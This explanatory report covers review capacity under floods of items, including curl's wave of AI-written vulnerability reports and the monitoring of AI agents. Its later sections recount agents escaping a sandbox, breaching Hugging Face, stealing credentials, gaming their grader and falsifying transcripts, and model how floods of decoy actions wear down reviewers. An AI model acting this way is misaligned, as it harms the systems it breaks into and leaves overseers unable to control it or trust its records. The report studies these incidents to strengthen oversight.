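AI triage, in which a model sorts items before people see them, saves far more work than any of these remedies. If reviewers spend one minute on each of 10,000 items a day, review costs $5,800 a day at the American wage used earlier. A model that clears 95% of the items leaves 500, which take about eight hours and $290 to review.

The savings depend on how reviewers use the model's labels. Reviewers may defer to them, especially when they are tired and the model is usually right. Suppose the model labels ten harmful items "probably harmless" and reviewers would recognize seven of them without the label. If they accept the label nine times out of ten without looking further, they catch fewer than one on average.

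Deference might be one reason AI aids have disappointed in practice. According to a grant summary on Grantome, tools for expert searchers, such as those who screen for breast cancer, have been less effective in use than theory predicts. The summary gives no figure, and such tools could fall short for other reasons.

Defenders can reduce deference by showing the model's verdict only after reviewers have recorded their own. They can measure deference by giving reviewers two sets of similar test items, one with a false "harmless" label and one with no label. If reviewers miss 10% of the unlabeled items and 40% of the mislabeled ones, they are relying heavily on the label.

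A model also repeats its mistakes more consistently than a group of people. Suppose a team of reviewers and a model each miss 10% of harmful items on average. An attacker who sends 100 copies of one harmful item to different reviewers will probably get some through, but other reviewers will catch it and can warn the team. If the model misses the item, all 100 copies may get through. The attacker can search for such an item in advance, as the automated attacks that evaded Google's Gemini probe showed.

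As with the first stage of a cascade, checking a random sample of the items the model cleared will rarely expose these blind spots. Because of the rare-target effect, reviewers are also more likely to miss the few harmful items that the sample does contain.

### Seeded test items

Airports deal with the lack of real targets by adding false ones. A system called threat image projection inserts prerecorded pictures of guns, knives or bombs into some X-ray images of passengers' bags, then shows screeners whether they caught the test item. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, screeners who miss too many test items must retrain and pass an exam before they return to work. Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the test items on average.

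Seeded test items can improve performance as well as measure it. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, a tenth of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 more images and gave feedback on them, students found more of the targets in the ordinary images without raising more false alarms. For about half of the students, all 50 extra images contained a target and were scattered throughout the task. The others got the 50 in one block, and only half of those contained a target. The two methods worked about equally well.

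In a later experiment with eye tracking, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Participants looked first at shapes that resembled the targets they had seen most often in the test items, but they did not look at more of each image. This explains why, in another experiment with two kinds of target, detection did not improve for a kind that never appeared among the test items. Defenders therefore need test items that cover the attacks they fear most, including new ones, and not just attacks that are easy to copy.

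Seeding enough test items may be expensive when real targets are very rare. The scattered version of the first experiment added one test item for every five ordinary images, and its base rate was already high at 10%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, a defender has to add nine test items per 1,000 to bring the combined share of real and test targets to about 1%, and 110 to bring it to 10%.

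The evidence on seeding is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of common targets helped, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each scan. The strongest reason to use seeding is to measure reviewers, though it may also improve detection.

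Unrealistic test items can make the measurement unreliable, because reviewers who learn to spot the flaws can score well and still miss real threats. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners judged that 34% of the test images looked wrong, for example because a gun seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items projected onto bags.

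### What a perfect score proves

Suppose reviewers catch all of n seeded items. If their true miss rate is m and each item is an independent test, the chance of such a perfect score is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

| Seeded items, all caught | Miss rate is below, with 95% confidence |
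|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Human reviewers will rarely get a perfect score on a long test. If they miss 36 of 300 items, as they would at the airport's average rate of 12%, their true miss rate is probably between 9% and 16%.

Measuring one reviewer's accuracy takes a long time. Screeners in the longer sessions of the 2023 airport study saw about 287 test images each over four months, or about five per session. Someone who misses 13% of threats still has a 50% chance of catching all five, so one session is almost no evidence of whether that person is tired. By pooling results across a team, the defender can detect much sooner that a flood is lowering accuracy, provided they keep adding test items during the flood.

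The bound applies only to attacks that resemble the test items. If a tenth of real attacks are of a kind the defender never seeded, and reviewers miss all of those, the true miss rate is at least 10% even if they catch all 300 test items. The tests also have to be independent. For an AI model that gives the same answer to the same input, 300 copies of one attack count as one test.

Test items added just before human review measure only the reviewers' accuracy. Items added at the start also test the filters and the AI triage, and they reveal attacks that never reach a person. Each item needs a hidden tag so that the defender can withdraw it if someone approves it. Airports guard against a different side effect of testing by rescreening the real bag behind every test image, in case the false threat distracted the screener from a genuine one.

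## What happened when AI flooded vulnerability reporting

Reports of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker misuse a program, still need human reviewers. Anyone can send a report, and many companies and projects run bug bounties, which pay for each real flaw. Triage means deciding whether a report is true, how serious the flaw is and what to fix first. AI has made reports much easier to write, but skilled reviewers still spend hours on triage.

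The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports it receives. His *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes a security team of seven experienced maintainers. They usually answer a report within an hour, but assessing it can take from hours to several days and usually involves several of them. They reject most reports, treat some as ordinary bugs and accept a few as vulnerabilities.

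### Plausible nonsense

The curl bounty began in April 2019, and for several years bad reports were easy to recognize. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, written in early 2024, Stenberg counted 415 reports, of which 64 described real vulnerabilities and 77 ordinary bugs. AI made the bad ones harder to dismiss. One report from December 2023 was written in good English and described a memory error in detail, with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times within 19 minutes without finding the error, then questioned the sender repeatedly before closing the report that afternoon.

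Some later reports included forged evidence. Stenberg's slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), analyze one of them. The function it described as faulty did not exist, the crash never happened, and the debugger output showing the crash was made up.

In earlier years, over 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 fewer than 5% did, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). At three or four reports a week, that is at most one real vulnerability every five weeks.

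The reward made it worthwhile to send bad reports anyway. The bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. A report with a 1% chance of a reward was therefore worth about $11 to its sender, far more than it cost to generate. HackerOne, the platform that received the reports, lowers the reputation of people who send bad ones and lets projects ban them, but Stenberg found these penalties too weak.

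### Ending the bounty

Stenberg ended the bounty and moved reporting to GitHub on January 31, 2026. Fewer reports arrived in February. In the February 12 issue of his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, he cautioned that the drop might be temporary and might be due to the move. The new inbox had already received some AI-written nonsense.

GitHub worked poorly for triage because the team could not label reports, discuss them without the sender seeing, or publish the ones they rejected. They returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without offering rewards. The volume then rose to about twice the 2025 rate, but nonsense reports almost disappeared. By April, the share of real vulnerabilities was back at 15% to 16% (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026).

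It is impossible to tell from these figures how much the end of the bounty contributed, because within about two months the rewards stopped and the inbox moved twice, while AI models were improving. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. The other projects' report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly over the year in which curl's rose sharply, so rewards alone do not explain the flood of nonsense. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and git, confirmed the same rise in good reports. Better models probably explain this wider rise, since decisions at curl cannot.

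The case does show that a flood can happen without payment, since the number of reports doubled after the rewards ended. Finding a flaw in such a widely used program still brings recognition. The rewards might have stopped soon anyway, because the fund that paid them also paused submissions that spring, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026).

### Valid reports faster than the team could handle them

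Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* for April 18, 2026 that a new report was arriving every 20 hours on average. Of these, 15% were real, so the team had to deal with more than one new vulnerability a week. That was at least six times the 2025 rate, although the number of reports had only doubled.

A real vulnerability also takes more work than a false one. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg lists the steps: verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and keep the reporter informed. By late May this work took up almost all of his working days, and a record 12 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. If a report takes four hours on average, one report every 20 hours adds up to 34 hours of work a week, or about one full-time job. Ten a day, the rate curl reached for a few days in October, would occupy five people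 full time.

The team also receives duplicates, because many people run the same tools. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan. The equivalent ratio for cleaning up after subscription bombing is 38, though the 400 figure assumes that a person reviews every finding.

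The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, except from customers with paid support contracts (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). The maintainers rested and caught up on other work. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while (*What the bliss taught us*, 2026).

They had expected a pile of delayed reports when they reopened. At April's rate, about 40 would have arrived during the pause. But *Daniel's week* for August 2026 records only seven in the first week, of which one was real. It is unclear what happened to the rest. Some researchers may have been on vacation or lost interest, and others may have kept their findings to themselves. Stenberg wrote in August that he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, though he would be surprised if they had.

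The flood returned in September. In *Daniel's week* for September 13, 2026, Stenberg reported that he had cleared the inbox, with 13 vulnerabilities confirmed, but had half a dozen new reports to assess by the end of that week. The October 14 release came with 24 published vulnerabilities, according to *Daniel's week* for October 16, 2026. One was high severity, the third such flaw since 2021. It could let an attacker run code on a victim's machine, but only after a long series of unlucky events.

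### Moving minor flaws into public view

Projects normally keep a reported vulnerability secret until they release a fix. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026 that curl began receiving about ten reports a day a few days after the October release. In response, he changed the policy, as he explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Since October 26, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws on its public GitHub page and kept only more serious ones private.

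Stenberg admits that this does not reduce the work per report, but he hopes that more people will share it. Public reporting also gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. He accepts this risk only for less serious flaws, which make up over 90% of reports. A researcher could also publish a dangerous flaw by mistake, but Stenberg says that reporters almost never understate what they have found. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) quotes a security mailing list participant who had already called public reports absurd in May, because they put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers.

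On November 5, soon after the new policy took effect, curl received 45 findings in a single email from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source programs for vulnerabilities. The project had asked to join the service. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team accepted five findings as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it reported.

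| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 415 reports, from 2019 to 2023 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| 2026, before the scanner's findings | About 15% | About 43% | About 42% |
| Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities in 2026 was about the same as before the flood of nonsense, but well over half of all reports now described something worth fixing. The scanner's 11% is not quite comparable with the other figures, because by November the team had begun to classify the most trivial vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs.

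Public handling has made some of the work easier. In *Daniel's week* for November 21, 2026, Stenberg counted eight new reports for the week, none of them a vulnerability, and found it very convenient to turn them into ordinary bug reports on the same site. The longer public list also gives volunteers more to work on. By then, over 200 people had contributed code that year, a record, though Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing contributions. Earlier waves of reports also subsided, so the policy may not have caused the drop from ten reports a day to eight a week.

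The flood is continuing. *Daniel's week* for December 5, 2026 lists 19 vulnerabilities to be published with the December 9 release. The team postponed another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner until after that release. The project had published 45 vulnerabilities by mid-September, according to *Daniel's week* for September 18, 2026. Adding October's 24 and the 19 still pending brings the year's total to 88. In April, Stenberg had predicted close to 50.

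### Why automated tests protected pull requests better

In January 2026, Stenberg wrote that AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) were troubling other projects but not curl. About 200 automated jobs build and test each pull request to curl, and no maintainer has to spend time on it until the jobs pass.

A vulnerability report has no equivalent test. AI tools now often supply a short program that reproduces the fault, but a person still has to judge whether the fault matters. All the scanner's findings came with such programs, but most of the findings turned out to be ordinary bugs. Stenberg says many of the faults that AI discovers appear only when a program combines curl's options in ways that nobody is likely to use.

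By October the automated jobs were no longer enough for pull requests either. AI-aided pull requests had increased steeply, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their AI agents had written. Tests can show that a change works, but not that its author can explain or maintain it. The team therefore limited each person to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not the person uses AI. Like the STOC conference's cap on papers, this does not limit the total. In December, Stenberg still reported a growing number of pull requests from a record number of new contributors.

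### Why curl neither ignores AI-written reports nor charges for them

Many people have advised Stenberg to ignore anything AI helped write. He replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent. A rule against AI would therefore reject everything, including real vulnerabilities. For example, Anthropic found the high-severity flaw that curl fixed in October, according to *Daniel's week* for November 14, 2026. Attackers can run similar tools and exploit whatever the maintainers ignore. Stenberg and some of his colleagues also sell support for curl, so they owe their customers secure releases.

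When Stenberg ended the bounty, he also rejected charging people to submit reports, though he left open the possibility of doing so later. Collecting money from many countries is complicated, refunds and complaints would create more work, and a fee would turn away some people with real findings. A fee might have deterred the nonsense reports of 2025, since it mainly burdens people who send many worthless reports. It would do less about a flood of valid reports, which curl wants to receive.

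### Invented vulnerabilities in official databases

A vulnerability may be listed publicly even if the project rejects the report. The CVE program keeps the standard public list of known vulnerabilities and gives each one a number. The curl project can assign numbers for its own software, but if it refuses, the reporter can appeal and someone else may assign one. In February 2026, a reporter appealed to MITRE, which runs the program, over an issue that curl had dismissed. Stenberg says this appeals process is why curl cannot simply dismiss every low-severity vulnerability.

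The official list also contains two curl vulnerabilities that the project considers bogus but has been unable to remove. The project lists them separately on its own security page. Both date from before curl could assign its own vulnerability numbers, and Stenberg does not blame AI for them.

Such an entry can create work for people outside the project. Many companies use scanners that compare their installed software with the list. A large US power company recently asked the curl team for help because its scanner had flagged an old copy of curl's code, which another program had installed. Those vulnerabilities were real, but an invented one can create the same work at every company whose scanner relies on the list.

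### Google's pause

In March 2026, Google's reward program for reports of flaws in its open-source software began to require stronger proof, such as a reproduction in the automated testing service OSS-Fuzz, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On October 1, the program stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in products such as the programming language Go. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid. Google still accepts some reports through other programs and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

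By then, Stenberg had seen almost no nonsense reports at curl for months. Curl's experience may have differed from Google's because Google still paid rewards and curl did not. The two may also count invalid reports differently. About 85% of the reports to curl in 2026 did not describe vulnerabilities, so a program that counts ordinary bugs as invalid could have described them the way Google described its own.

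Google kept its bug bounty for Chrome but lowered the rewards. SecurityWeek reports that some are now a tenth of what they were, while a complete attack can still earn up to $250,000. This should discourage reports of minor flaws without deterring people who find serious ones.

### Microsoft's queue

Microsoft has kept its bug bounty open and still has to read the reports it receives. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Casey Ellis, who helped build the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, recounts a talk by Joe Miller on running Microsoft's queue. Submissions had grown tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem did not exist. The share of reports with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%.

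At 24%, about 2,400 reports a month describe nothing that needs fixing. Disproving them takes at least 2,400 hours, the full-time work of about 15 engineers. Before the tenfold rise, Microsoft presumably received about 1,000 reports a month, so a 42% share of bad reports would have taken 420 hours at the same rate. The time lost to bad reports can therefore grow almost sixfold even as their share falls.

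These figures are second-hand, and Microsoft's own account is much vaguer. In April, Microsoft (2026) said its security team processes thousands of reports each year, whereas 10,000 a month would be 120,000 a year. The April description may reflect earlier years, or Miller may have counted submissions differently.

Microsoft's payments to security researchers have grown much more slowly than its queue of bug reports. It paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, up from $17 million to 344 the year before, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*. If the payment and queue figures are both right, most of the additional reports probably earned nothing.

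Valid findings also strain Microsoft, even when they come from its own scans. ProPublica reviewed internal records about flaws that Microsoft had found with Mythos, an Anthropic model. The company focused on fixing the critical and important flaws and planned to deal with moderate ones eventually. The records did not mention low-severity flaws.

### Whether to restrict who can report

Ellis accepts limits on AI-assisted reports or on little-known researchers as a temporary measure, but calls them a "Band-Aid". A real vulnerability remains dangerous if the report is rejected, no matter who found it. He mostly blames triage. Many queues, including those he helped design, are meant never to reject a real vulnerability, so a skilled person spends an hour on every plausible report. That worked when plausible but false reports were rare.

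Ellis still defends the aim itself, because a false alarm takes an hour, whereas a mistaken rejection leaves the flaw open and discourages the researcher from reporting again. The next person to find the flaw may not report it. He would improve reports by educating researchers and giving them better tools.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Go, doubts that most reports still deserve special treatment. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) explains that maintainers used to owe reporters a quick answer and public credit in return for knowledge of a flaw and secrecy until a fix was ready. AI has made both less valuable, because maintainers can now look for flaws by running a model themselves, and attackers can do the same without waiting for a public report. The scarce resource is the ability to tell which findings are real, and an unknown reporter cannot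 help much with that. Valsorda argues that reading through an inbox yields about as many real flaws as reading through a model's own output. He had thought that curl's July pause went too far, but while writing the essay he found he had no argument left against it.

Several maintainers and researchers replied to the essay. Frederik Braun pointed out that some reports are still special, and Valsorda agreed that very severe flaws and highly trusted reporters need a separate process. Juho Forsén, who has reported many flaws in Go, wanted maintainers to put more effort into relationships with individual researchers. Valsorda doubts the effort would be worthwhile often enough. William Woodruff, who triages well over a dozen reports a week, finds it easier than before to ban people who send nonsense, because someone else will soon report the same flaw properly.

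Woodruff's point weakens Ellis's case for never rejecting a real report. Suppose maintainers wrongly reject a fifth of real reports. If three people report the same flaw and the maintainers judge each report independently, they miss the flaw less than 1% of the time. But they may reject all three for the same mistaken reason, and only one person may report a flaw that is hard to find.

The disagreement depends largely on whether maintainers could find the same flaws themselves. The evidence from curl is mixed. The project already used AI tools to analyze its code and review changes, yet its most serious flaw in three years was reported by an outsider, Anthropic. Valsorda would probably have treated Anthropic as a special source. The same report from a stranger would have been much harder to pick out among ten reports a day.

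## Monitoring AI systems under deliberate flooding

AI companies also have far more items to check than people can read, but unlike curl, they can slow or stop the accounts and AI agents that produce them. They need this power because agents now run commands, change files and use passwords, and these actions can cause permanent damage.

### The oversight pipeline

A typical pipeline starts with automated monitors that screen users' prompts and agents' actions, often with the cascades of probes and classifiers described earlier. An AI reviewer then examines the flagged items with more context and more time per item. A small human team decides the cases that the AI reviewer cannot settle, and can pause an agent or close an account. A log records every prompt and action, including those that no monitor flagged.

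OpenAI strengthened its monitoring pipeline after an incident in July 2026, when agents it was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes monitors that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

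A decision to stop an agent helps only if the agent stops. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead, from an effective gate, which enforces the reviewer's decision. Jarmak also recommends using error rates to calculate expected queue volumes.

In the earlier example from OpenAI's programming agent Codex, an AI reviewer examined 720 of 10,000 actions and denied seven. If a company ran 1,000 agents that each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 8.6 million actions a day. At the Codex rates, a rough estimate is 620,000 AI reviews and 6,000 denials a day. If people spent two minutes on each denial, the company would need about 25 full-time reviewers. If people saw only 1% of the denials, the work would take about two hours a day. An attacker who raised the share of denials sent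 to people to 10% would increase the work to about 20 hours a day, even if the number of actions stayed the same.

Few public figures show how many cases people handle. Anthropic has published the share of traffic that its classifiers flag, and OpenAI the share of actions that its AI reviewer denies, but neither figure shows how many cases go to human reviewers. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) gives a count for a research system that sorts agents' failures by severity. Fixed rules left 10,210 findings to automated monitoring and sent 243 to people, cutting the number that analysts had to review by a factor of 43. This reduction measures the work saved, but the rules' safety depends on how many serious failures they rated as minor, since people never see those.

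### Floods from users and volume from agents

When users flood an AI company with prompts, the defenses are mostly the ones described earlier, such as limits per account, identity checks and closing accounts after repeated flags.

Agents, by contrast, produce a huge volume of items without anyone planning a flood. An agent fixing a program may run hundreds of harmless commands, and its operator pays for each one. The operator also pays for the checks, so the cost ratio that favors spammers does not apply, and the operator can treat monitoring as part of the cost of running an agent. If an automated check adds 5% to the cost of each action, doubling the number of agents doubles the monitoring bill, but monitoring still adds only 5%.

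A company can double its number of AI agents in minutes, but hiring and training twice as many human reviewers takes months. Attackers can also plant text that makes an agent take many extra actions as decoys, and the operator pays for those actions too.

An agent pursuing a goal its operator never approved could in principle distract reviewers on purpose. In the July incident, however, OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. The agents mostly tried to fool the program that graded their tasks.

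High traffic volume can be a warning sign. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Staff restoring the server noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. A monitor on total volume can catch such a surge even if each request looks harmless. Alerts about agents also need a separate queue from users' prompts, so that a flood of prompts cannot delay a decision about an agent that is changing a real system.

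### The power to pause

Pausing an agent usually costs little compared with the damage it could do. Suppose each agent does work worth $10 an hour. Pausing 1,000 agents for half an hour delays $5,000 worth of work, most of which can continue afterwards. If a real attack would cost $5 million, pausing is worthwhile even if only one alert in 1,000 is real. But abruptly stopping an agent that controls a hospital's equipment or is halfway through moving a database can also do harm, so such agents need a safe state to return to before anyone pauses them.

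The company that runs a model can also probe its internal calculations with very little extra computation and read its full chain of thought, while outsiders such as the maintainers of curl see only the text of a report. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

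That estimate comes from an incident OpenAI had already studied, and the company had used hindsight to help its monitoring catch the same kinds of behavior, so the estimate is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehavior. Judging the burden on staff would also require knowing how often the monitors raise false alarms.

In July the monitors covered a significant majority of OpenAI's internal use of coding agents, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or evaluations. A company that tests only the monitored part of its system under heavy load would miss this kind of gap.

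### When harm comes before review

Agents can outpace even a fast human response. In OpenAI's timeline of July 11, agents first made a Hugging Face server disclose internal data at 4:38 a.m. By 5:04, working credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on a message board that the agents shared. Those 26 minutes are shorter than OpenAI's new 30-minute target for notifying staff, who then have another 30 minutes to investigate.

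At 12:03 p.m. on July 19, a security tool raised an alert about agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. At 2:43 p.m., agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. If staff had received a page at 12:03 and paused the agents half an hour later, they would probably have prevented this. Human review within half an hour can limit an attack that unfolds over hours, but actions that can do permanent damage within minutes need a check beforehand that blocks them if the check itself fails.

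One team had already seen signs in late May, when it observed unauthorized internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security alert on June 27 led responders to agents that were using such a board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the July 4 outage, other staff rebuilt the server and the evaluations resumed. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

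These failures are evidence of missing coverage and poor escalation more than of overload. People looked at the June alert and reached the wrong conclusion. Extra reviewers would have helped only if one had connected the alert with what the other team saw in May. Pipelines therefore need a record of past alerts, including dismissed ones, that every responder can search.

### What the logs made possible

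Complete logs let investigators look for harmful actions that nobody noticed at the time, though only after the damage is done. OpenAI used AI to search the records of millions of past runs for similar behavior, and found that some of it had increased during training.

OpenAI also gave access to three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation organization METR and one from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six days they spent at OpenAI studying how about 1,200 agents had communicated. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The message board contained 1.2 million entries, which the investigators reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long.

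Even if each transcript had been only a million tokens long, reading them all at normal speed would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided for free. The tests had launched tens of thousands of agents, and analyzing 10,000 transcripts at that price would cost about $3 million.

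To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but the transcripts had gaps and captured only a little over 90% of it. Defenders can use the same check wherever two systems record the same events, for example by comparing an agent's transcript with the logs of the servers it contacted.

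The investigators estimated that agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately receive. The two accounts may refer to different records. In either case, a defender should keep a copy of the log on a system the agents cannot reach.

### Monitors that share a weakness

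METR's investigators had to rely on AI agents that made mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents condensed text that was too long to read, but their own analysis was also too long to read, at well over a thousand pages, and often didn't highlight the main findings. This made their work difficult to check.

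The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attacking agents. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators found no specific evidence that either agent was lying, but they could not rule out deliberate deception elsewhere in the analysis.

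A second opinion from the same model can therefore repeat an error or make it worse. This matters especially in a flood, when people have time to read only the AI reviewer's summary. As in a cascade, a second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. The defender can test this by giving both the same seeded items.

### Human reviewers under strain

At software companies, AI agents can already produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, at a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

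The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

The next table applies these shares to every 100 pull requests that the company handled before the increase.

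| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Without any human review | 11 | 99 |

Commented reviews per reviewer rose by only about a tenth. Reviewers seem to have had a nearly fixed capacity for careful work, and most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or received no human review.

The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise, so AI review may have been good enough for this company's ordinary work. He et al. caution that this measure misses many defects. Nobody was known to be attacking the company, and a reviewer that handles honest mistakes well may still miss deliberately disguised code.

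*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-aided pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap. Among developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. The same developers' rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

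### How often people approve what an agent asks

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command. Frequent requests can cause a form of alert fatigue that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that rate could be reasonable. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they pay closer attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

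Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The human testers added almost nothing to the classifier. It missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and they caught only six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

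Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, though the drop may also reflect that people who click quickly get through more requests. The testers had less to lose than they would have had on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

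Many users reduce permission requests themselves. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that almost half of active command-line users have created rules that approve some commands automatically. An operator may therefore believe that a system fails closed because it waits for a person's approval, when that person has already set it to proceed without asking.

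In automatic mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This keeps legitimate work from stalling and may alert the user that something is wrong. But human reviewers did far worse than the classifier in Anthropic's test, and this fallback relies on them just when an agent is producing many suspicious actions. For dangerous actions, it would be safer to pause the agent and show the user one summary of everything it tried to do.

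### A load test for the whole pipeline

Public results from load tests of a complete oversight pipeline are hard to find. Anthropic's experiment measured how people's accuracy changed with the number of requests, but did not include a shared queue or a team of reviewers.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a flood in which an attacker hides one malicious action behind harmless ones. A monitor escalates some of the actions to a reviewer, who is perfectly accurate for the first 25 and then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further one, down to 20%. If the monitor escalates 88% of harmless actions, sending 50 of them gives the malicious action a 40% chance of approval. If it escalates only 26%, the reviewer stays perfectly accurate until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions, but the chance of approval still reaches 80% at about 250.

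A monitor that escalates fewer actions also lets more dangerous ones through without review, which this part of the simulation appears to leave out. When Turan counted both the monitor's misses and those of the same reviewer, the safest policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated. These shares are high partly because the test used 125 deliberately difficult actions. The result also depends on an invented reviewer who starts out perfect and never regains lost accuracy, whereas the people in Anthropic's test missed most dangerous commands from the beginning.

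The owner of a pipeline can replace such assumptions with measurements:

1. Before the test, set the highest acceptable miss rate and the longest acceptable delay for each kind of action.
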